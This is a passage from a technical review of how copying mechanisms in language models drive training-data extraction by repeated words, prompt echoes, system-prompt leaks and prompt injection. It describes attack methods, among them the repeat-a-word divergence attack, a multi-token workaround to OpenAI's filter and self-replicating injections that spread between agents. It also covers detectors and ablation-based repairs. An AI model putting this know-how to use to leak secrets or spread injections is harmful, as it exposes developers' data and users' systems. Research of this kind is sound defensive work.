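The most effective words released over 100 times as much training text as the least effective. In these tests, ChatGPT diverged only when the repeated word was a single token. When asked to repeat a word of more than one token, it either kept repeating it indefinitely or declined the task.

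The researchers could measure this contrast in the instruct model because OpenAI made its token probabilities available. After about 250 repeats of a one-token word, the probability of another repeat fell rapidly from 90 percent to below 0.1 percent. For words of two or three tokens, it was still above 99 percent after several thousand repeats.

The result for longer words fits copying feedback, but the one-token result is the opposite of what copying feedback predicts. Something must interfere with copying when the context is one token repeated hundreds of times.

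### Later models and OpenAI's response

The expanded study tested 12 open models, and all of them diverged. The rates varied even between models of similar size, from 32 percent for OPT 1.3B to 85 percent for Pythia 1.4B. But the models almost never produced training text after diverging. They did so in less than 0.05 percent of cases for two Pythia models and less than 0.14 percent for LLaMA 65B.

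Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44 percent of 3,750 outputs. Regurgitated text made up 0.35 percent of the tokens in those divergent outputs and came from 23 training documents. In its original form, the attack did not work on GPT-4.

Nasr and colleagues informed OpenAI in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. Around the time of publication, OpenAI began rejecting prompts that repeated a single token many times, according to *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024), a report on security research at Dropbox. Breitenbach and Wood found that repeating some multi-token sequences still made both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 diverge. GPT-3.5 reproduced parts of a software manual, matching up to 43 consecutive tokens exactly, and GPT-4 wrote a close but imperfect copy of a passage from Genesis.

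OpenAI confirmed these findings in January 2024 and extended its filter within days. It also added a time limit for very long requests. Such a filter blocks one type of prompt but leaves the memorised text in the weights. Ahmed and colleagues still extracted books from commercial models by other means in 2025.

The Dropbox results also show that divergence can occur with words longer than one token. Breitenbach and Wood put thousands of repeats into the prompt, whereas Nasr and colleagues mostly had the model produce them, so the two sets of tests are not directly comparable.

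### Attention sinks

The best explanation of why models fail to keep repeating a word involves attention sinks. Softmax makes a head's attention across all positions add up to 100 percent, even if nothing in the text is useful to the head. Trained models put most of the surplus on one position, the sink, which is usually the first position, whatever token is there. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often gets the most attention in 98 percent of heads.

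Heads can attend to the sink with little effect because the first token's "values", the content that heads copy from a position, are unusually small, as Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. When the researchers trained models of up to a billion parameters with attention weights that did not have to add up to 100 percent, no sinks appeared.

A model trained with an attention sink depends on it, though. Some programs save memory by discarding the oldest tokens in a long text. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), discarding the first few tokens increases prediction error by orders of magnitude, and keeping just four of them prevents this.

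### How a repeated token passes for the first one

A model has to identify the first token before it can use it as an attention sink. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced how models identify it, mainly by studying the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

1. In the first attention layer, heads prefer to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself. This marks its representation as different from all the others.
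2. In an early MLP layer, one or two "sink neurons" respond to the mark and add very large values to the token's representation.
3. Heads in later layers attend heavily to this enlarged representation.

In a long run of one token, nearly every position a head can attend to contains the same token, so the first step produces almost the same result as if the token stood alone. The sink neurons then become active for the repeated tokens too, and later layers process each repeated token as if it began the text.

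Two newer studies support the second step, although neither concerns repeated words. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, also find that the MLP in the second layer of Llama 2 7B enlarges the first token. For the affected numbers in the representation, they approximate what the MLP adds as

λ (s · h)²

where *h* is the token's representation after rescaling to a standard length, *s* is a fixed direction and λ is a large constant. Because of the square, a token that lines up with *s* half as well as the first token does gets only a quarter of the enlargement. This may be why the model tolerates so many repeats before it fails. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise traces sinks to one layer, after which the first token's representation points in almost the same direction whatever the input.

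### The convergence theorem

Yona and colleagues also prove that the confusion is unavoidable if the run is long enough. If a text has *k* tokens of introduction followed by *n* copies of a token *x*, the model's representation of the last copy approaches, as *n* grows, the representation *x* would have if it were the entire text.

The reason is easiest to see in the first layer. A head's output is a weighted average of the content it reads, and every copy of *x* supplies the same content, so the average of a thousand copies equals a single copy. Only the introduction makes a difference, and its share of the attention shrinks. If a head attends equally to all positions, an introduction of 10 tokens gets 9 percent of its attention after 100 repeats and 1 percent after 1,000. More generally, the gap between the two attention outputs in the first layer is at most

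2rk exp(δ) / n

where *r* is the size of the largest content vector and δ limits how strongly a head can favour one token over another.

The proof assumes that the introduction has a fixed length and that a small change in a layer's input cannot cause an arbitrarily large change in its output. It also assumes that positional information affects only the heads' attention weights, by a limited amount, and not the values they combine. This is true of rotary position embeddings, which LLaMA and Mistral use, but not of GPT-2, which adds position directly to each token's representation.

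An experiment by Gu and colleagues confirms that this difference matters. They gave models sequences in which every token, including the first, was the same, and measured the share of attention heads that gave the first position more than 30 percent of their attention on average. On ordinary text, the share was between 92 and 99 percent in Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. On the repeated token, it was zero in all three, because the heads spread their attention evenly among the copies. In GPT2-XL, it fell only from 77 to 62 percent.

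The theorem does not specify how many repeats a real model needs. If a head's score for one token in the introduction is 8 points higher than for the repeated token, it takes about 3,000 copies of the repeated token to draw as much attention as that one token. The number of repeats needed could therefore exceed what fits in the longest text a model can process. For the four words Yona and colleagues tried in LLaMA-2, though, 500 repeats brought the first attention layer's output close to its output for a single token.

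This reasoning also explains why longer words are safer. If a word has two tokens, a head that attends equally to both combines them into a mixture that matches neither. Yona and colleagues also showed that the effect can occur without exact repeats, so a model can process other text as if it were a first token too.

### Evidence from ablation

Yona and colleagues identified the sink neurons by looking for the neurons that added most to the first token's representation and setting them to zero. They found sink neurons in four models, and the number of repeats needed before a false sink appeared varied widely between models.

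| Model | Repeats needed | Sink neurons |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 450 | 1 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 1,000 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 | 2 |

In all four, the ablation greatly reduced the enlarged representations at both the real first token and the repeated ones. This is good evidence that the same few neurons cause the enlargement in both places.

The evidence for the other steps is weaker. The ablation measured the size of representations, not where later heads attended, and one can change without the other. When Sun and colleagues changed how models normalise their activity, the enlarged representations disappeared but the sinks remained. A repair that holds a sink neuron at its normal level gives better support for the whole chain, because it stopped the divergence in the examples tested. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that the first attention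 layer's behaviour was specific to LLaMA-2, so other models may recognise the first token differently.

Even in LLaMA-2, repeating some tokens, such as "bit" or "dust", did not produce a sink. The theorem applies to every token, so either these tokens need more repeats than the test included or they would not activate the sink neurons even on their own.

The account may not apply to models with newer forms of attention. Some designs add a gate that lets a head output nothing, which removes the need for a sink, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* explains. Without sink neurons, a model could still fail to repeat a word, but for a different reason.

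### The end-of-document hypothesis

Nasr and colleagues had already suggested another explanation. Developers usually join many documents into one long training sequence, with a special marker between them. A model learns to start afresh after each marker, because the text before it doesn't help predict the text after it. A long repetition might have the same effect as the marker.

Researchers tested the idea of a reset in LLaMA 7B by comparing attention queries in the last layer. As the model processed a repeated token, its queries quickly became similar to the query at the marker that opens every text. This did not happen with text that the model had generated normally. The result is a correlation, and LLaMA 7B diverged without releasing training text, so the test supports the idea of a reset more than it explains ChatGPT's behavior.

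In *little bobby endoftext*, Carlini describes a separate bug that let ChatGPT produce a real end-of-document marker in the middle of a reply. The model then wrote text unrelated to the conversation, as if it were sampling documents at random.

The two explanations are compatible, and the sink mechanism could be how a repetition comes to resemble the start of a document. They differ slightly on what should come next. Any document could follow a marker, but under the theorem the model should continue as if a document had just opened with the repeated word. ChatGPT's output is weak evidence for this, since repeating words for literary works led to complete poems and paragraphs from novels. A proper test would compare the text that follows a long repetition with the text a model writes when given the same word once.

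### The missing link to training text

The sink account explains why a model stops repeating the word. Yona and colleagues say it is still unclear how this leads the model to release training data. In their example, Pythia 12B wrote a paragraph about 3D printing after 50 repeats of a short word. The paragraph resembles a web page in the training data but paraphrases it, so it is not regurgitation. A model that had never memorised the page could have written something similar.

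A reset to the start of a document may partly explain the release of training text, because the model will have memorised some of the documents it begins. But a reset alone should release about as much training text as other openings do, and the measured amounts differ. With random five-token prompts, 0.79 percent of LLaMA 65B's tokens belonged to sequences in the web collection, yet the model almost never produced training text after diverging. ChatGPT produced about three times as much training text after diverging as the instruct model did with random prompts. These comparisons are rough, because the figures for open models after divergence count cases rather than tokens, and ChatGPT was not built from the instruct model.

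Nasr and colleagues speculate that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on the same data many times. In other models, they found that more passes through the data increased the share they could extract. This could explain why ChatGPT had more training text to release than the open models, but not why repeating one word released it so effectively.

Repetition may have mattered mainly because it interrupted ChatGPT's conversational behaviour. In the expanded study, Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 ordinary documents to make it continue a text instead of replying to it. Without any repetition, 4.3 percent of its tokens belonged to memorised sequences, a higher share than repeating words had produced. Chat training was evidently suppressing much of the model's recall, and anything that disabled the conversational behaviour could have had a similar effect.

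Researchers could use open models to test directly whether sinks play any further role. They could activate the sink neurons in the middle of ordinary, non-repeating text and count how often the model begins to recite its training data. If it did so no more often than after an equally strong disturbance to other neurons, the false sink would explain only why the model fails to repeat the word.

### A breakdown of copying

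The findings about sinks suggest why copying fails on a long run of one word. Such a run should be the easiest text to copy, because an induction head could attend to any earlier position in it and still promote the correct token. But heads get little information from a sink, and a sink's representation is nearly the same whatever the token was. Once the repeated tokens have become sinks, a copying head may no longer be able to get the information about which word to copy. To check this, researchers would have to record what induction heads output as the run gets longer.

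Divergence is therefore the opposite of a runaway loop, in which copying continues when the model should have stopped. The same request can lead to either failure. When Wang and colleagues asked five chat models for up to 512 copies of a token, the models usually wrote too many. In three of the four models in the sink study, a false sink appeared only after at least 1,000 repeats, so copying may not have broken down yet in Wang's tests.

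A model can also go from one failure to the other. After a prompt containing 16,000 repeats of a word, Breitenbach and Wood saw GPT-3.5 repeat one short sentence until it reached its length limit. In another test, GPT-4 moved from a repeated phrase to several passages from the Bible, then got stuck on a single verse. Copying had failed on the repeated prompt but seems to have worked again on an ordinary sentence, where neighbouring tokens differ and none resembles the first token.

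## Echoed prompts, leaked system prompts and injected instructions

Models can copy their prompts without being asked, reveal hidden instructions that they should keep private, and follow instructions planted in text that they should only read. Copying heads could play a part in all three, but copying an instruction is different from obeying it. A model summarising a web page can quote a planted instruction in full without acting on it. It can also obey the instruction, perhaps by recommending a particular hotel, and repeat only the hotel's name.

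| Failure | Does it require copying from the context? | Does it require obeying the wrong instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt echo | Yes | No |
| Word-for-word leak of a system prompt | Yes | Usually |
| Injected instruction | No | Yes |
| Self-replicating injection | Yes | Yes |

Copying heads are an obvious candidate explanation for the behavior in the middle column. The last column raises the separate question of why the model treated that instruction as authoritative.

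### Echoes that nobody asked for

*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* tested six small chat models from five families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The researchers built two sets of 384 prompts that were likely to set off echoes. For the first set, each model wrote short texts such as tutorials and code snippets. The researchers gave each text back to the same model as a prompt and kept it if one of ten replies copied a stretch covering at least 40 percent of it. For the second set, they fed each reply back to the model as its next prompt, ten times. The final prompts often sounded like something an assistant would say and made no request.

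These are the shares of replies to the second set that began with a full or partial copy of the prompt:

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.01% | 0.26% | 0.52% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.13% | 3.65% | 3.65% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 8.95% | 9.38% | 9.11% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.27% | 1.30% | 1.56% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.29% | 0.52% | 1.56% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 2.27% | 10.16% | 12.50% |

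Most models echoed more at low temperatures, so unlucky sampling alone doesn't explain the echoes. In Gemma, temperature mainly changed how far the copying went. At a temperature of 1 every echo broke off before the end of the prompt, while at 0 most were complete. We would expect this if copying is by far the most likely continuation at each step but sampling sometimes picks another token. For example, if the prompt has 100 tokens and the model copies each with a probability of 97 percent, an echo that has started will get through the first 40 tokens 30 percent of the time and the whole prompt only 5 percent of the time, whereas greedy decoding would copy all of it.

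The rates say little about ordinary conversations, because the researchers selected prompts that provoke echoes. Even so, most models rarely echoed them.

Memorised training text could be one cause of echoes. The researchers searched the public instruction-tuning data of OLMo and SmolLM for the first five words of each prompt. For OLMo, they found a match for 32.6 percent of the prompts that produced echoes and 9.4 percent of those that did not. For SmolLM, the gap was smaller, at 26.3 against 18.0 percent. A five-word match is weak evidence of memorisation, since a common opening can appear in many documents. The model can also copy words from its prompt without having memorised them. Still, if replies in the training data often open with the same five words as the prompt, the model may start its own reply with those words and then copy more of the prompt.

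To test how often models continue an echo once it has started, the researchers took 128 prompts that had not produced echoes and forced the reply to begin with the prompt's first few tokens. Gemma then echoed 16.1 percent of the time with two forced tokens and 39.9 percent with five. Qwen almost never echoed spontaneously but reached 39.8 percent with five, so it seems quite able to continue an echo that it would be very unlikely to begin. OLMo-2 1B reached only 7.7 percent, so the models also differ in how often they continue an echo.

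Copying is the natural explanation, but language models wrote these prompts, so a model given the same opening might produce some of the same words without copying them. Forcing those five tokens after an unrelated prompt would show how often that happens.

The ablation provides more direct evidence. The researchers ranked each model's heads by prefix-matching score, switched off the top 16, and repeated the test on both prompt sets at a temperature of 1. The table gives the number of echoes in 15,360 replies.

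| Model | All heads on | 16 copying heads off | 16 random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96 | 2 | 43 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 764 | 0 | 715 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 109 | 0 | 86 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 53 | 2 | 54 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 302 | 6 | 226 |

The result is clearest in Gemma, where switching off eight copying heads left a single echo, while switching off 16 random heads made little difference. In Llama, switching off random heads removed more than half the echoes, so part of the drop from switching off copying heads may come from general disturbance to the model. Qwen produced too few echoes to tell us much.

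The main weakness is that the researchers didn't check whether the ablated models still gave sensible answers. A model that can no longer write coherent text will also stop echoing its prompt, and random heads are a poor control for this if the copying heads matter more to the model in general. The count also covers only exact copies at the start of a reply, so it would miss an echo that concept induction heads had paraphrased.

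Because the copying heads were off from the first token, the ablation also can't show whether they help start an echo or only continue it. Combining the ablation with the forced openings would separate the two effects. The existing results are consistent with several things starting an echo and copying heads continuing it, but the heads may also help start it.

### Attention during a system prompt leak

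A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places before the user's conversation, normally out of the user's sight. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?*, studied how models come to reveal these instructions to users who ask for them. A model of ordinary size has about a thousand attention heads, too many to inspect by eye, so they devised a score for how closely each head follows the system prompt as the model copies it:

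score = (a₁ × a₂ × … × a_N)^(1/N)

Here *N* is the length of the prompt in tokens, and *aₜ* is the head's attention between the *t*-th token of the original and the *t*-th token of the copy. The score is a geometric mean, which one low value can pull down sharply, so a head has to follow the prompt almost token by token to score highly. If a head's attention is 0.5 for nine tokens out of ten and 0.001 for the other, its ordinary average is 0.45 but its score is only 0.27.

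In three cases where a model leaked its prompt exactly, 8 to 10 attention heads had unusually high scores. They were largely the same heads for different prompts, and all of them came after the first three layers. On a map of a head's attention, the pattern appears as a line parallel to the diagonal.

Liang and colleagues don't connect these heads to induction, but they strongly resemble induction heads. An induction head attends to the token that should come next, so during a long copy its attention moves through the original one token at a time. Whether these heads do the same depends on what *aₜ* means. If *aₜ* is the attention the model uses while choosing the *t*-th token, the head attends to the token it is about to copy, as an induction head does. If *aₜ* is the attention from that token once the model has written it, the head attends to an earlier copy of the current token, which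 does not by itself supply the next one. The two patterns are only one position apart and look almost identical on an attention map, but a prefix-matching test on the same heads would distinguish them.

The comparison with failed leaks is also less informative than it looks, because a refusal contains no copy of the prompt. The *t*-th word of the refusal is unrelated to the *t*-th word of the prompt, so the score is bound to be low. Liang and colleagues suggest that pruning the 8 to 10 heads might stop leaks, but they did not test this.

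Their other results give some support to copying as the explanation. Long system prompts written in ordinary prose almost never leaked in full, while technical descriptions of software functions sometimes did. These descriptions contain web addresses and generated keys, which a model can hardly reconstruct from the general meaning. Copying token by token is the obvious way to get them right, although some of the descriptions were public and could have been in the training data.

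Familiar prompts, meaning those the model could predict better, also leaked more often, but familiarity may not be the cause. When the researchers reworded prompts to make them less predictable, exact leaks from Llama-2 7B rose from 37 to 59 percent. Rewording them to be more predictable raised the rate to 67 percent.

A defence against prompt leaks provides the most useful result for separating copying from obedience. When the researchers added a decoy prompt, exact leaks of the real one fell from 37 to 9 percent, and the parallel line now ran from the decoy to the model's reply. The model was still obeying the request and still copying, but it copied the decoy instead of the real prompt.

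### Leaks despite instructions to keep a secret

System prompts often include instructions not to reveal them, but these have limited effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms. Between 81 and 93.5 percent leaked their system prompts, depending on the platform, and about 52 percent of the leaking applications had instructions against it. When a developer could not confirm a leak, the researchers counted it if the model gave consistent text in at least 7 of 10 attempts and two reviewers agreed. A model could repeatedly invent the same plausible prompt, so these rates may be somewhat high.

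Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, avoided this problem by hiding a random 16-character string in the system prompt. An AI agent, guided by a researcher, tried to obtain the string from 363 models. It succeeded with 296 and failed with 50. The other 17 could not be tested, for example because they produce only audio. Since no model could have guessed the random string or recalled it from training, every success involved getting it from the context.

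One success shows that a model put a user's request above the developer's instruction at least once. It doesn't show how often the model would do so, or that it would reveal a customer's medical records as readily as a meaningless code. The 50 failures are even weaker evidence about copying. Those models could probably repeat 16 characters if the developer allowed it, and presumably didn't because they followed the developer's instruction instead of the user's.

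Yang and colleagues looked for that decision in the attention of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared the average attention paid to the secrecy instruction, *A*(secrecy), with that paid to the user's hostile request, *A*(request):

ratio = A(secrecy) / (A(secrecy) + A(request))

The ratio tended to be lower when an attack succeeded, even at the first token of the reply. This shift, called "attention drift", concerns which instruction influences the model. The ratio leaves out attention to the rest of the system prompt, which is the text the model copies, so it provides no evidence about how the copying works.

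Their explanation of the drift is weaker than the observation. They argue that the request's tokens match the model's current query slightly better and that softmax then magnifies this advantage. To show this, they count only attention scores of zero or above, arguing that negative scores contribute almost nothing. But softmax depends only on the differences between scores. A score of −1 still gets 37 percent as much attention as a score of 0, so the analysis may leave out tokens that matter.

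### The distraction effect

In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) studied prompt injection by measuring attention from the last input token, just before the reply begins. Certain heads normally attend to the original instruction at this point, but when the data contained an injected instruction, their attention shifted towards it. The researchers call this the "distraction effect".

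They turned the effect into a detector. First they gave a model 30 harmless sentences, with and without a simple injection, and measured how much attention each head paid to the original instruction. They kept a head if

(μ₁ − 4σ₁) − (μ₂ + 4σ₂) > 0

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation without an injection, and μ₂ and σ₂ are the same figures with one. The margin of four standard deviations on each side is so wide that only about 0.3 percent of the heads in Llama 3 8B passed, or three out of 1,024. The detector averages the attention these heads pay to the original instruction and raises an alarm if it is low.

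The usual measure of such a detector is AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal input. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, Hung and colleagues' detector scored 0.99 to 1.00 on one collection of attacks and 0.97 to 0.99 on another. Averaging over all of Llama 3's heads lowered its score on the second collection from 0.99 to 0.82, so the signal is concentrated in a few heads.

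The shift is related to whether an attack succeeds, as well as whether one is present. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), Attention Tracker's average score on a Qwen model was 0.808 for successful attacks and 0.475 for unsuccessful ones. On a Gemma model, the averages were 0.771 and 0.522.

None of this establishes that the shift causes the model to obey, let alone that the model is copying. As with prefix matching, attention shows where a head reads but not what it writes. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers edited a model's internal activity to make it produce the wrong name. The heads responsible for the name still attended to the right name in the prompt while writing the wrong one. A model may also need to attend to an injected instruction to recognise it as an attack.

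Some evidence suggests that attention to injected text has a causal effect on whether an attack succeeds. *IterInject* (2026) reports that artificially raising or lowering this attention changed the outcome of some attacks on Qwen3.5-27B. Learned attention gates, as in *Heads of Security* (2026), rely on a similar idea. But a model has to attend to an instruction to follow it, so reducing that attention should make the model less likely to follow the instruction whether or not copying is involved.

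The way Hung and colleagues selected their heads makes the role of copying harder to judge. The original instruction told the model to say one word and the injection told it to say another, so obeying the injection meant copying a word from it. Some of the selected heads could therefore be ordinary copying heads that had found the word to copy. However, the same heads also detected attacks that asked for different tasks, such as classifying spam. Nobody seems to have measured these heads' prefix-matching scores.

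### Confusion over who is speaking

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) proposes an explanation of prompt injection that doesn't involve copying. A chat model receives the whole conversation as one stream of tokens, with tags marking which parts come from the developer, the user, an outside tool or the model itself. The researchers propose that models judge the source of a text mainly by how it sounds, so a model can treat a command on a web page as if it came from the user because it sounds like a user.

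To test this, they trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal activity which tag surrounded a piece of text. They used the same web text inside every tag so the classifier couldn't rely on the wording. Then they placed real user messages inside the tag for tool output. In four models, the messages still looked like user text internally, with the classifier giving "user" an average probability of 76 to 88 percent and "tool" no more than 20 percent.

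The researchers made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to give away a file, embedding the same command in various surrounding texts. The attempts succeeded 2 percent of the time when the model's internal representation of the command least resembled that of user text, and 70 percent of the time when it most resembled it. This relationship remained when Ye and colleagues controlled for the source the surrounding text claimed to come from, though that text might have persuaded the model in some other way. In a separate attack that imitated a trusted role, they reworded the text to remove the resemblance while keeping its argument, and the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. This is stronger evidence that the resemblance matters, because it shows the effect of changing the style.

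Role confusion might also contribute to prompt echoes. Many of the prompts in the second set of *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* sounded like an assistant but appeared in the user's turn. If a model processes such a prompt as its own reply, it might be more likely to repeat it. Running the classifier on those prompts would be an easy way to test this.

Reading a role from a model's activity doesn't prove that the model uses it. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested for a causal effect, mainly in Qwen-2.5-7B. They found the direction in the model's activity that best separates commands to carry out from commands that are only data. They then swapped only the part of the activity along this direction between a request that needed a weather tool and one that needed a calculator. In layers 8 to 16, the swap never changed the model's choice of tool. In layers 18 to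 22, it changed the choice in 82 to 98 percent of cases, even though the role was already readable in earlier layers.

This result is odd because both requests were genuine user instructions. They had the same role, so swapping only role information should have changed very little. In the later layers, the direction must therefore also carry information about which tool to call. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not isolate role.

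Their experiments on simulated attacks are easier to interpret. They copied the model's full internal state at layer 20 from runs where an attack had worked into runs where the model had resisted, and the attack then succeeded in 65.4 percent of those runs. Copying the state from resisted runs into hijacked runs cut the attack's success rate there to 15.2 percent. The full state just before the model acts evidently contains much of the decision, but it also contains many other things.

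Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, reached a similar conclusion about users who tell a model to abandon its assigned role. In Qwen3-4B, the model they studied most, a classifier could detect the attack from the first layer onwards, but changing the model's state had little effect in the first half of the network. Across the models they tested, they reversed 77 to 92 percent of the failures by replacing the state in later layers with an average from runs where the model resisted the attack. On two public collections of more varied attacks, they reversed only about 12 percent. For instructions hidden in retrieved documents, the intervention in their first test worked no better than inserting a random vector.

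They also tried to find which component of the most sensitive layer was responsible. Replacing only the output of that layer's attention heads reversed 21 percent of failures, as did replacing only the output of its MLP. Replacing the full state reversed about 90 percent, so most of the information had arrived from earlier layers. Copying heads there could have supplied some of it, but none of these experiments switched off induction heads.

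A fairly simple experiment could separate copying from instruction-following. Researchers could plant two harmless instructions in the same style, one asking the model to reproduce a random string from the instruction and the other asking for an answer whose words don't appear there. If copying heads only copy, disabling them should make the model fail at the first task but still follow the second instruction. If the model stopped following both but could still answer ordinary requests, the heads would have a role in injection beyond copying.

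### Injections that copy themselves

A self-replicating injection tells a model to pass the injection on. The model has to obey it and also has to reproduce enough of it to work on the next model. The chance of infecting another agent is roughly

p = P(next agent obeys) × P(instruction arrives intact)

and the injection tends to spread if each infected agent meets more than 1/*p* others. With a 60 percent chance of obedience and a 90 percent chance of a usable copy, two contacts are enough. If obedience falls to 5 percent, it takes more than 22.

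An early example of a self-replicating injection was Morris II, a worm that Cohen and colleagues built in 2024. According to *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024), it compromised one user's AI assistant and spread malicious prompts to other users, such as by email. Lee and Tiwari studied teams of agents that pass work along a chain. When each agent saw only part of the earlier messages, injections that didn't replicate had trouble getting past the second agent. Self-replicating injections went further, but they succeeded about 20 percent less often than when all agents shared the complete message history. With a shared history, the software delivers the injection to every agent, so the models don't have to copy it as much.

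In that study's analysis of why attacks failed, GPT-4o ignored 66 percent of self-replicating injections, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo ignored 9 percent. GPT-3.5 more often passed on an incomplete copy or did nothing useful. Overall, attacks still succeeded more often against GPT-4o, because once it accepted an injection, it carried it out and copied it more accurately.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models vary widely in their susceptibility to ideas and instructions that spread by persuading agents to adopt them. In one set of tests, agents met in pairs, and the researchers erased each agent's conversation between meetings, leaving only its files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, even when the instructions were already in its own settings, and it warned the other agent about them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible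 as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model isn't always safer. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's settings gave nearly complete protection, and the protection held when the researchers developed new messages to get around it.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also recorded where transmission failed. When an agent saved the instructions in a file that it loaded automatically at the start of each session, it infected the next agent 55 percent of the time. In 23 percent of cases it didn't pass the instructions on, and in 22 percent the next agent didn't adopt them. When the instructions were in another file, only 17 percent of attempts succeeded, and most of the failures occurred because the infected agent never passed the instructions on.

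Exact copying mattered more for preserving the message than for spreading it. When agents used their own words, the content gradually changed. One message about the rights of AI systems lost its position on rights after several exchanges, yet agents kept passing on what was left. Messages that agents copied word for word stayed much more stable, but even rare copying errors add up quickly. If an agent copies each token correctly 99.9 percent of the time, a 300-token message has a 74 percent chance of staying unchanged after one exchange and only a 5 percent chance after ten.

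These studies measured agents' behavior and did not examine their attention heads. Induction heads would be well suited to reproducing a long message exactly, and concept induction heads could help an agent paraphrase it. But an agent that can run commands may also duplicate a file without generating any of its text, which requires no copying head.

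## Repairs that act on the copying components

Silencing 31 attention heads ended many of the loops that Doan and colleagues studied, and switching off 16 heads almost eliminated prompt echoes in small chat models. A usable repair must also preserve the model's ability to copy when it should. Decoding rules and changes to training can also reduce repetition, but this section covers repairs that act on a trained model's heads, neurons or stored context.

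### What removing induction heads costs

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, measured the cost in two models. They used labelling tasks like those of Doan and colleagues, in which, for example, alternating letters have the label "Foo" and random letters have the label "Bar". They then applied mean ablation to the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, and to random heads in the same layers. These are the accuracies with ten examples, where guessing gives about 50 percent:

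| Model | All heads | Without top 1% of induction heads | Without top 3% | Without 3% of heads at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 91.3% | 59.7% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| InternLM2-20B | 88.1% | 73.4% | 72.5% | 84.1% |

Doan and colleagues silenced the same share, three percent, to reduce loops in a very similar Llama model. So the intervention that reduces loops can also reduce this kind of in-context learning to guesswork.

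Crosbie and Shutova also kept the heads active but blocked their attention to labels and separators that had followed similar tokens earlier. With 3 percent of heads restricted this way, accuracy was 58.7 percent in Llama and 61.2 percent in InternLM. Most of the damage therefore came from losing the induction pattern rather than other functions of these heads.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, attribute much of the accuracy lost when induction heads are removed to a different group, function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate, such as giving a word's opposite. The two groups are related. In most of the 12 models they studied, the top induction heads also had higher function-vector scores than roughly 90 to 95 percent of heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing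 induction heads but sparing the top 2 percent of function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads but sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop in accuracy.

This suggests that a repair could weaken copying and keep most in-context learning if it avoided the function-vector heads. But the two studies used different tasks. A model can learn the labels "Foo" and "Bar" only from the examples, whereas Yin and Steinhardt describe their correct answers as absent from the prompt, so copying heads can help less. The model that Şahin and colleagues trained without a reward for copying was good at past tenses and capitals but bad at finding a name in a text. Sparing the function-vector heads would probably not protect performance on tasks like finding a name.

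### Scaling induction heads down

Wang and colleagues weaken the induction heads gradually instead of removing them. At step *t* of the reply, their method, called descaling, changes each induction head's output to

new output = old output / log(t + 2)

The heads are down to 48 percent of their normal strength at step 6, 22 percent at step 100 and 16 percent at step 512. If a head's influence shrinks in proportion to its output, the toxicity ratio τ, the induction heads' share of all heads' influence, becomes

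τ′ = τ / ((1 − τ) log(t + 2) + τ)

At step 512, a ratio of 0.65 falls to 0.23.

Wang and colleagues' theorem that descaling never raises the ratio is false at step 0, where the divisor is log 2, or about 0.69. Dividing by it strengthens the heads by 44 percent and raises a ratio of 0.65 to 0.73. This affects only one token, so it hardly matters in practice, and counting steps from 1 would fix the theorem. The assumption of proportional influence is a bigger weakness, because later components, such as copy-suppression heads, can react to the change.

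The reported results also conflict. Wang and colleagues write that the repaired Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct follows requested counts accurately up to 512, the largest number they tested, but they also report that it produced an average of 118.9 copies when asked for 512. By that figure, the repair ended the runaway repetition but made the model stop less than a quarter of the way through. Dividing by *t* instead of its logarithm gave 186.7 copies, closer to the request, although they rank that version lower. Halving the heads' output throughout did not stop the runaway repetition.

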